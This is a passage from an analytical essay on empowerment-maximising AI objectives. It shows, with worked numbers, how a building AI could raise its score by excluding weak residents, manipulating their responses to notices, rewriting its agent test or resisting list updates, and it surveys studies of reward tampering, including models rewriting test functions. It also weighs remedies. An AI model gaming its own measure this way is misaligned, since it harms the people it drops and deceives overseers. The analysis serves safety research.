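Suppose the set contains the two people with 3 bits and a woman with none, so that P is −0.32. If the AI gives her 3 bits, P rises to 1.42, and if it gives her 10 bits, P rises to 1.99. If it leaves her out of the set, P rises to 2. No amount of help can match that, because removing her has the same effect on P as giving her unlimited power. This follows from an axiom that adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, which Heitzig and Potham adopted to keep the formula focused on people with little power.

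One person affects P less in a larger building, but the AI can still gain a lot with little effort by leaving her out. If 39 residents have 3 bits each and one has none, the AI can raise P by 0.27 just by deleting that one from a list, which is as much as it would gain by doubling the options of 16 of her neighbours.

The formula also protects a person's last bit only while that person is in the set. If two tenants have 1 bit each, P is 0, and taking one tenant's bit can't raise P. If the AI first drops that tenant from the set, P rises to 1. The AI can then raise P to 2 by transferring her bit to the other tenant.

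Their AI chooses actions at random, giving higher-scoring ones higher probabilities, partly to limit the harm from actions that only seem empowering. In the simplest case, where the AI looks one step ahead, an action that scores D higher in P is 2^(βD) times as likely to be chosen, where β sets how strictly the AI maximises. In the example with three people, dropping the woman with no power raises P by log₂ 5, so the AI is 5 times as likely to drop her as to leave the list alone if β is 1, and 3,125 times as likely if β is 5.

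Averaging would let the AI gain by adding anyone above the average or dropping anyone below it. No aggregation rule can eliminate the incentive. If the score depends at all on an entity's empowerment, the score with that entity in the set varies with its empowerment, while the score without it doesn't. The two scores can't be equal at every level of empowerment, so at some level the AI gains by either adding or dropping the entity.

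The gain depends on how the AI evaluates future states. It has a reason to make someone fail the test next year only if it judges each future state by the list that would apply then, rather than by today's list. But if designers train an AI with rewards calculated from an updated list, training will favour behaviour that shortens or lengthens the list, whether or not the AI plans it.

### Changing the world

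An AI can change who counts by changing the entities themselves. Suppose the building AI maximises a simple sum, and counts a system as an agent if it adapts when told that its actions have new effects. The thermostats fail this test. The AI then fits 30 of them with a small language model that can read notices, and gives each a valve with sixteen positions. They now pass and add 120 bits to the sum, as many as the 40 tenants do. The AI hasn't misreported anything, because the new thermostats do adapt. But the landlord wanted the tenants to have more options, and they have the same number as before.

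Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the AI would gain by making weak residents fail the test for who counts. Suppose two residents have 3 bits each, and a neighbour who can choose between two laundry slots has 1, so that P is 0.42. The AI fills in slot seven on her booking form until she is used to accepting it. Later it changes what slot seven books and mentions the change at the bottom of a long message. She keeps accepting slot seven and so fails the test. P rises to 2, whereas offering her eight slots would have raised it only to 1.42. Few people would see a pre-filled form as an attack, because most find such forms convenient.

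The AI's best tactic depends on the test. If the AI instead tested for behaviour that a goal predicts well, her habit might help her pass, because she would seem to want slot seven. The AI would then do better to reshuffle the slots every week until her choices looked random.

In both cases, the AI's control over what residents know gives it some control over who passes. Heitzig and Potham already expect some manipulation of people's beliefs when the set of agents is fixed. They write that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if true beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. An AI that also ran the test could gain by keeping a weak resident uninformed, even if this made her worse off.

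People also move, die and have children. If the AI counts whoever lives in the building now, its score under Heitzig and Potham's formula rises when the least powerful tenant moves out. If the list of people is fixed, someone who died would presumably stay in the sum with almost no power, lowering the score about as much as one person can. If the list is updated, the same death could raise the score, and a newborn baby, who can do very little, would lower it. Cannell worried that an AI might try to end human reproduction because of the cost of raising children, but here the AI would have a reason to do so even if children cost nothing.

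### Changing the description

The AI can also raise P by describing the same people differently, since the number of agents depends partly on the frame. Suppose the 40 residents are 20 couples, and each resident has 3 bits. If the AI counts each resident separately, P is −2.32. If it counts each couple as one household, it has 20 agents with 6 bits each, because the partners choose independently. P rises to 1.68, though nobody has gained any options.

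The causal procedure can itself merge people who share a goal, so this description isn't absurd. But after a couple is merged, one partner could be harmed by losing all her options while the other gained 3 bits, and the household would still have 6. Under a simple sum, the AI gains nothing by merging couples, since the total is 120 bits either way. It could gain by splitting agents, for example by listing a tenant and her obedient assistant separately, which would count the same bookings twice.

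Heitzig and Potham warn that their own approach could produce convenient descriptions. Their AI relies on a world model, which describes how the world works and how people behave in it. In 2025, they wrote that faults in training this model could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and so to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people make decisions. In 2026, they added that the problem could also start with the choice of how detailed the model is or the choice of people's possible goals. They call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach, which would include these components.

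Wishful thinking about behaviour could harm the neighbour with dementia. With an accurate model of how she chooses, the AI would offer her two rooms rather than eight. If the model wrongly treated her choices as being as reliable as the tenant's, the AI would open all eight and record a large improvement, even though she was worse off.

The list of goals is just as easy to expand. Heitzig and Potham note that it is open to manipulation because it may contain many more variations of some goals than of others. Suppose a resident can reliably make her flat either warm or cool, which gives her 1 bit. If the AI replaces "warm" with eight goals, each a slightly different temperature she can reliably reach, she has nine attainable goals and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham consider making every state in the world model a possible goal, to avoid writing a separate list. The score would then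 depend on how finely the model divides the world, which is one of the choices they warn about.

A convenient description can also come true because the AI acts on it. Suppose the AI predicts that a resident will never use the roof garden, so it stops telling her when the garden is open. She doesn't use it, and the records seem to confirm the prediction. Heitzig and Potham say that any world model used to make decisions will sometimes have to make predictions that affect the outcome they predict. If the AI made such a prediction about whether someone adapts to changes, it could end up leaving her out of the counted set, and a later check against the records might find nothing wrong.

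### Changing the test

The AI's most direct option is to change the test for who counts. Suppose it maintains the software that decides this, and residents count if they respond to a notice within 30 days. Thirty-six residents have 3 bits each and respond within hours. The other four have 1 bit each and take about a week, because they are ill or seldom read their messages.

The AI shortens the limit to one day. The four slow residents now fail, and P rises from −2.70 to −2.17. If the AI had given them as many options as everyone else, P would have risen only to −2.32. The AI could offer a respectable reason for shortening the limit, such as getting results sooner.

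If the AI could change the test without limits, it would maximize P by letting nobody pass, because the sum inside the logarithm would then be zero and P would be infinite. A designer could easily forbid an empty set, but the best remaining set would contain only the most powerful person in the building, probably the landlord. If P were a simple sum instead, the AI would do best with a test that everything with an actuator passes.

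When an AI stops counting someone, its score also stops showing harm to that person. Yang and colleagues could tell that their assistant had disempowered the bystander only because they calculated the bystander's empowerment themselves after training. A landlord who looked only at the building AI's score would see it improve steadily while the four slow residents lost what options they had.

### False names

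People can also change who is counted by registering under several names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied how to tell from messages alone whether two names belong to different senders. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

The checker can set a task that uses most of a sender's resources, such as a computational puzzle with a time limit. But the task must be easy enough for the weakest computer that needs to pass, so a computer 50 times as powerful can pass as 50 residents. If the checker tests different names on different nights, even one weak computer can pass as any number of residents, because it can do a new task each night.

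Asking accepted residents to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If four residents are enough to admit a newcomer, four dishonest accounts can admit as many false ones as they like. The honest residents also have to check newcomers at the same time. If 40 of them check on different nights, one weak computer could approach ten separate groups of four under ten names and get all ten admitted.

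Douceur adds that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever allocated the addresses. A proposed privacy feature, unrelated to the network, would have undermined that allocation. Similarly, a building's AI that counted one person per door key would rely on the locksmith, and might not detect it if the locksmith began to cut spares.

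His proofs assume an honest checker, so they apply even to a well-meaning AI. But the building AI has a stake in the result, because under a simple sum every false name raises its score. It therefore has no reason to look for false names.

Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the AI and a person who uses false names have opposite interests. Suppose one of two residents with 3 bits each invents a flatmate with no options. Giving the flatmate 1 bit raises P by 0.74, while giving either real resident another bit raises it by only 0.07. The AI would therefore direct its help to the flatmate, and the inventor would receive it. But the AI would score higher still if it removed the flatmate from the list. This gives it a strong reason to reject false names, but also to exclude real people who have few options.

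Auctions have a similar problem. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if no bidder can do better than by bidding honestly under a single name, whatever the others do. In a standard design, each winner pays the amount by which their participation reduces the value that the other bidders receive, which makes honest bidding the best policy for anyone who has only one name.

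Suppose one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. If the first bidder uses one name, he wins both goods and pays 12, the value the rival loses. If he uses two names and bids 7 for a different good under each, he still wins both. If either name were absent, the rival would win the pair, which he values at 12. With both present, the good won under the other name counts as 7. The first bidder therefore pays the difference of 5 under each name and gets the pair for 10.

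Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction selling several goods in combination can be false-name-proof and also always give the goods to those who value them most. The same figures show why. An auction with both properties can't charge someone who wants a single good more than about 5, because that bidder could win it by claiming to value it at just over 5. It also can't charge more than about 10 for the pair, or the bidder who wants both would bid under two names. But then someone who values the pair at 11 could win it for about 10 by claiming to value it at 14, even though the rival values it at 12.

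This theorem is about auctions with payments, so it doesn't show that every counting rule must fail. The definition of false-name-proofness is easier to apply to rules for counting agents. A simple sum isn't false-name-proof, because a tenant with two accounts can count twice. Heitzig and Potham's formula is false-name-proof from the AI's side, because an extra name always lowers P. But Yokoo and colleagues considered only bidders who can add names, not remove rivals. An AI that controls the counted set can remove anyone, so a formula that gives it no reason to invent people can still reward it for ignoring real ones.

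### Whether AI systems act on their scoring

A possible gain is dangerous only if an AI pursues it. Controlled studies show that language models can learn to interfere with how they are scored, but these studies provide little evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained language models on programming tasks and deliberately let them alter the environment that tested their programs, though it didn't prompt them to do so. In some training runs, a model rewrote the test function to print a message instead of checking the answer, so every program passed. The building AI that maintains its own test software would have the same kind of access. The study is weaker evidence about an AI that would first have to obtain that access.

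An AI may also raise its score without changing the scoring system. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in adapted versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid tasks from 2017. Each agent could see its reward but not a separate measure of safety. Training the agents directly on the reward reliably increased it, but safety didn't improve and sometimes got worse. The paper concludes that this is a structural result of optimising a stand-in for the real goal. That may be right, but small grids are limited evidence about capable systems in general. The counted set would be another such stand-in, since the AI would see the score but not whether the right people were on the list.

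*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and rates their evidence for reward hacking as consistent but weak. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models exploited loopholes in their tasks. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 per cent of trials in the new environments, but neither further training against gaming nor harmlessness training eliminated it. According to the review, it is settled that models can behave this way, and the main uncertainty is how they behave under natural conditions.

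Outside such staged settings, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the AI agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face had taken a sustained interest in their evaluation's scorer. This makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as a product of artificial training, although one incident can't show how common the behaviour is.

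No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI would manipulate which agents count. The closest is probably *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which simulated systems that recommend content. A recommender can do better by choosing content more skilfully, as its designers intend, or by changing its audience. The study used population-based training, which runs several versions of a system at once and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. Recommenders trained this way changed their users' interests earlier, faster and further than others did. They also changed the make-up of the user base more than other recommenders that performed equally well.

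These recommenders didn't need to plan to change their audience, because training favoured versions that changed it. An AI that empowered whoever passed its test could drift in the same way towards a convenient set of systems to count as agents. But the simulated recommenders didn't classify anyone, and their score measured success with users, not how much the users were empowered.

Researchers could test this directly in Yang and colleagues' grids, where each agent's empowerment is already measured separately from the assistant's score. They could count only agents that adapt when the grid's rules change, and give the assistant some control over which agents learn of the changes. They could then train one assistant on a simple sum and another on Heitzig and Potham's formula. If the argument from the formulas is right, the assistant trained on the sum would help more agents qualify for the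 score, while the other would keep the weakest agents from learning of the changes.

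## Can the classification be protected from the AI that uses it?

Designers can block most of the obvious ways for an AI to change who counts as an agent, but each remedy has drawbacks, often for people who are hard to classify. Designers can fix who counts in advance, let someone else decide, or calculate the AI's score so that it gains nothing by changing who counts. The last approach is probably the most useful, but it can fail if the AI learns who counts from records it helped to produce.

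### A list fixed at a date

Suppose the landlord writes down the names of the 40 residents on 1 January, and the building AI uses that list from then on. Then new scripts and false names can't inflate the score, and the AI can't raise it by dropping anyone.

The list soon goes out of date. If a tenth of the residents move out each year and others take their places, only about 24 of the original 40 will remain after five years. The 16 newcomers won't count, and neither will a child born in February. Mistakes also persist, so a lodger the landlord didn't know about on 1 January will still be missing years later.

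Less obviously, keeping the dead on the list makes help for the living count for less under Heitzig and Potham's formula. Suppose ten residents have died and count as having no power, while the other 30 have 3 bits each. With ξ, the extra weight for the least powerful, set to 1, giving every living resident another bit would raise the score by only 0.21. With the ten names removed, it would raise the score by 1. At a β of 5, the AI would be about twice as likely to make the improvement as to do nothing if the names stayed on the list, and 32 times as likely if they were removed.

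Somebody therefore has to correct the list. Additions need the most scrutiny if the AI's score is a simple sum, and removals need the most if it is calculated with Heitzig and Potham's formula. Every new name lowers the AI's score under their formula, so a landlord who used it could fairly safely accept the AI's reports of newborn babies, but he couldn't rely on the AI to report them.

### An outside registrar

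The landlord could instead give the caretaker sole authority to add names to the list and remove them. Personhood credentials would similarly give part of the decision to whoever issues them. The AI can no longer edit the list, but it may still influence the person who does.

The caretaker knows most residents by sight, but he might ask the AI about someone he seldom sees. The AI could truthfully answer that she hasn't responded to a notice since March, without mentioning that it put the notices at the bottom of long messages.

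In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a method that would make such evidence less misleading. They want to train a system that predicts events without trying to influence them. Before training, they sort its data into facts, such as direct measurements, and records that somebody said something. The caretaker's file would then read "the building AI reported on 3 May that she ignored the notice" instead of "she ignored the notice", which leaves open whether she did.

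This protects better against false reports than against selective ones. The AI could measure a resident's lift journeys accurately but record only the weeks when she was ill. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has chosen the data to produce a particular result, and they don't analyse attacks of that kind.

A registrar therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Random checks could provide it for an AI that serves millions of strangers. Suppose the AI has excluded 50,000 accounts and 1 per cent of them belong to real people. If the registrar picks 300 of the excluded accounts at random and investigates each one independently, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about 95 per cent. The chance would be nearly the same for 5 million exclusions at the same error rate. The registrar has to choose the sample, because the AI could pick only accounts it had excluded correctly,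 such as those belonging to thermostats.

### Judging plans by today's list

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) considers an AI that can alter the function that calculates its reward. One of the paper's solutions is to have the AI evaluate every predicted future with its current reward function. The AI then gains nothing by altering the function, because it doesn't use the altered version to compare plans.

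We can apply this to the counted set. In the earlier example of two people with 3 bits each and a woman with none, the AI got its highest score by deleting the woman from the list. If it scores futures by today's list instead, deleting her leaves the score at −0.32, because she still counts and has no options. Giving her 3 bits raises the score to 1.42, so helping her is now the better plan.

If the AI keeps only today's test for what counts as an agent, it can't gain by shortening the time residents have to respond to a notice. But it can still gain by changing who passes, for example by fitting thermostats with language models that adapt to notices. If it instead keeps today's list of agents, it gains nothing from either change.

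The AI's plans may take years to carry out, and the caretaker may change the list during that time. An AI that expects this could have a reason to stop him. For example, if he is about to add a newborn baby, the AI's later decisions will serve her too, and today's list gives it no reason to want that. Everitt and colleagues discuss a version that plans as if it will keep using today's function. That version has no reason to protect the list, but its plans can be inconsistent. It might spend a year preparing a flat for someone, then abandon the work when the caretaker removes that person from the list.

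Designers also have to apply the same principle in training by calculating each reward from the list as it stood at the start of the episode.

### Leaving one path out of the score

An alternative lets the list change but gives the AI no credit for changing it. An action can affect a score in several ways, some of which go through parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a user's political opinions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train the AI only on the effects of its actions that don't go through those parts.

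For the building AI, the part to leave out is who passes the test. An action can raise the score by giving residents more options, which is what the landlord wants, or by changing who counts. To exclude the second effect, the designers choose a default action a₀ and predict who would pass if the AI took it. They then calculate

score(a) = P(options after action a, counted set after action a₀)

In the earlier example of the neighbour with two laundry slots, pre-filling her booking form made her fail the test and so raised P to 2. The new calculation still counts her, because she would have passed under the default. Pre-filling the form now leaves P at 0.42, while offering her eight slots raises it to 1.42.

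Unlike a fixed list, this calculation can include a child who would be born next year under the default. If the AI prevented her birth, the calculation would still include her, presumably with no power, so the AI would gain nothing by preventing it.

The result depends on the default. Doing nothing would bias the result, because the building AI sends the notices that residents have to respond to. Without those notices, nobody would hear about any change and everyone would fail. A better default would be to send each resident a short, clear notice at the usual time.

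Path-specific objectives also remove only the incentive to stop people from counting as agents, so the AI can still do this by accident. For example, it may use pre-filled forms to save work, and its objective gives it no reason to avoid them if some residents stop making choices as a result. Someone still has to watch for such side effects.

### The recommender that learned from its users

A design of this kind can look safe and still leave the incentive in place. Kenton and colleagues show this with a content recommender, which might push users towards extreme views because that makes them easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, based on a model of the user's original opinions. A diagram of this design shows no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward, which suggests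 that the system has no incentive to change them.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model came from. Developers commonly train such models on clicks from past users who had already seen recommendations. If people reacted differently to recommended content, the data would be different, and so would the model's predictions and the content that earned the most reward. The system's policy would therefore adapt to how its recommendations change people. Under their definition of agency, a system that adapts in this way is influencing people in pursuit of a goal.

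The original diagram didn't show this, because it left out how the model was made. Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of model in mind, which Farquhar and colleagues describe in more detail. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust such a diagram only if no mechanism in it except the agents' policies responds to another. They think this is often a reasonable assumption, but it doesn't hold for a model trained on data that the system affects.

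It wouldn't hold for a learned classifier of agents either. Suppose the building AI's classifier learns from records of who responded to notices, and the landlord retrains it every January. Last year the AI wrote long notices, and the share of older residents who responded fell from 90 to 60 per cent. The new classifier learns that older people rarely adapt, and it stops counting them as agents. Even if the AI judged every plan by the list of agents it had at the time, the classifier still depends on how residents react to the AI's notices, just as the user model depended on how people reacted to recommendations.

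Designers could avoid the problem by training the classifier on records from before the AI arrived, or from buildings that don't have one, and then leaving it unchanged. The classifier would slowly go out of date, as a fixed list would. They could also let the caretaker send his own short notice to four residents chosen at random each month, and train the classifier only on the responses. With 40 residents, each would receive a notice about once every ten months, so the classifier would learn slowly. The AI would have much less control over the results, though it could still affect them, for example by tiring residents with its own messages.

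### Predictions that affect what they predict

Even a classifier trained on good data can make predictions that come true only because the AI acts on them, as in the roof garden example. Heitzig and Potham suggest that counterfactual querying might help with such predictions. In the simplest version, the designers ask the classifier how likely a resident would be to respond to notices if nobody ever saw the classifier's answer.

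*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), one of the two papers they cite for the idea, argues against this simple form because the assumption that nobody sees the answer is false once somebody has read it. The answer then describes a world in which nobody read it, rather than the actual one. For example, a founder who asks whether her company will succeed wants to know what will happen after she and her investors have read the forecast.

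I think this objection is weaker for classification. The AI needs to know whether a resident can adapt, and that shouldn't depend on whether the AI has given up on her. So the right question is whether she could adapt if nobody had acted on the answer.

But if the AI needs to predict whether she will respond to next month's notice, its forecast should still be correct after it has acted on it. Several forecasts may meet this condition. In Heitzig's example, announcing that the founder has a 10 per cent chance of success discourages everyone enough to make that forecast correct, while announcing 90 per cent encourages them enough to make that one correct. A system that picks one of these forecasts is choosing the person's future. If the building AI could pick, it could choose whichever forecast gave it the better counted set.

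Heitzig's remedy is to report a range of probabilities, set by a fixed rule so that the system has no choice in what it reports. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the probability if nothing were announced to the value that repeated announcements would settle on. Suppose a resident has an 80 per cent chance of responding if the classifier announces nothing, and announcing a probability p changes her chance to 0.2 + 0.6p, because the AI sends fewer reminders when the announced probability is lower. Announcing 80 per cent lowers her chance to 68 per cent, announcing 68 lowers it to 61, and the sequence settles at 50. The classifier therefore reports "50 to 80 per cent". If the AI counts everyone whose upper figure is at least 60 per cent as an agent, it includes her. A single forecast would have excluded her, because the only one that remains correct after it is announced is 50 per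 cent.

The range still depends on what happens when the system gives no answer. In Heitzig's detailed version of the case, the founder's chance is then 40 per cent. The smallest range his rule allows includes the pessimistic forecast of 10 per cent but not the optimistic one of 90 per cent. An AI that controlled how residents are treated before any prediction is made could lower that 40 per cent figure. Heitzig also offers a wider range that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which would prevent this but be less informative.

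Bengio and colleagues try to remove the incentive to choose a convenient answer. They train their predictor on a fixed dataset and don't reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. It can predict the effects of releasing an answer, but those effects don't feed back into the same round of training. A separate program decides which answers to release, using written criteria that people can inspect.

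A predictor of this kind could act as registrar, but three gaps would remain. The effects of its answers can enter the data for a later round of training, so the next predictor could classify a resident as unresponsive because the AI had stopped informing them. The argument for the predictor's safety covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but a single modest error can exclude a resident. Bengio and colleagues also don't claim that an agent built on top of the predictor would be safe, and the building's AI would be such an agent.

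### Maximising less strictly

Heitzig and Potham's AI maximises softly, favouring higher-scoring actions without always taking the best one. The parameter β_r, called β in the earlier examples, sets how strictly it does this, and they would choose its value by weighing two risks. If β_r is too low, the AI often takes actions that are disempowering by its own measure. If it is too high, the AI exploits errors in the measure and takes actions that only seem empowering, which would include changing who counts as an agent.

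Suppose the AI has 100 possible actions. One helps a resident and adds 1 bit to the score, one removes a resident from the counted set and adds 2 bits, and the other 98 change nothing. The table shows how often the AI would choose to help a resident or remove one from the counted set, and how often it would help if removal were impossible.

| β_r | Helps | Removes someone | Helps, if removal is impossible |
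|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 37.6% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 88.7% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% |

No setting makes the AI more likely to help someone than to remove them, because removal has the higher score. At a β_r of 1 it rarely removes anyone, but it does something useless 94 per cent of the time. Small risks also add up when the damage lasts. If the AI makes this choice once a month, a 3.8 per cent chance of removing someone each time becomes a 38 per cent chance within a year.

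Soft maximisation works better when the gain from interference is small. In the building with 39 residents at 3 bits and one at zero, dropping the resident at zero adds only 0.27 bits. If the AI's other 99 actions changed nothing, it would drop her about 2.5 per cent of the time even at a β_r of 5. Soft maximisation therefore limits the damage from small errors in the measure but doesn't make a large error safe.

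Heitzig and Potham also mention the option of giving the AI a different main task and requiring only that long-term human power never fall below its starting level. While power was above that level, the AI would gain nothing by changing who counts. But if its main task reduced the residents' options too far, the AI could meet the requirement again by removing a weak resident from the calculation.

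### How sure should the AI be before it counts someone?

None of these remedies gives the registrar a rule for doubtful cases. Leaving out a person is a worse mistake than counting a thermostat. The AI may waste an improvement on the thermostat, but it may take away the person's options without any effect on its score.

Suppose p is the probability that a candidate is a person, D is the cost of counting a device, and E is the cost of excluding a person. Counting the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pE. Counting is therefore better when

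p > D / (D + E)

If counting a thermostat as an agent is as bad as excluding a person, the threshold is 0.5. If excluding a person is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 0.02. The threshold of 0.9 that seemed reasonable for keeping out thermostats would be right only if counting a thermostat were nine times as bad as excluding a person.

Suppose a registrar has to classify 1,000 people and 10,000 devices, and sorts them by the strength of the evidence that each is a person. The table shows what happens if he counts everything at or above a given strength. The first two cost columns assume that the AI doesn't interfere. The last assumes that the AI's score is a simple sum, so it builds new devices that just meet the registrar's standard. It can build 5,000 with weak evidence of being a person, 1,000 with medium evidence, 100 with strong evidence, and none with very strong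 evidence.

| Weakest evidence accepted | People excluded | Original devices counted | Cost if mistakes are equally bad | Cost if excluding a person is 50 times as bad | The same, after the AI builds devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 100 | 10 | 110 | 5,010 | 5,010 |
| Strong | 30 | 40 | 70 | 1,540 | 1,640 |
| Medium | 12 | 200 | 212 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Weak | 2 | 500 | 502 | 600 | 5,600 |

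If the two mistakes were equally bad, the registrar should require strong evidence. If excluding a person is 50 times as bad, he should accept weak evidence, which excludes only 2 people. But once the AI can build borderline cases, accepting weak evidence becomes the worst choice in the table. He should then require strong evidence again, which excludes 30 people instead of 2, although nothing about those people has changed.

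Stopping the new devices from counting would be better than raising the standard. If the AI judges its plans by a list made before it built the devices, it has no reason to build them, and the registrar can go on accepting weak evidence. He could also investigate doubtful cases one by one. If the AI didn't interfere, 28 people and 460 devices would meet the weak standard but not the strong one, and checking them would take perhaps a few weeks. But if the AI still had an incentive to add devices, it could create thousands more cases for him to check.

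Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the AI would instead try to weaken the evidence for real people. Suppose it can lower the evidence for everyone below the top group by one level, perhaps by sending confusing notices. Accepting weak evidence is still the best of these choices, but it now excludes 12 people instead of 2. A stricter standard would make this worse, so the registrar has to know whether the AI gains from strengthening or weakening the evidence before he decides how to respond.
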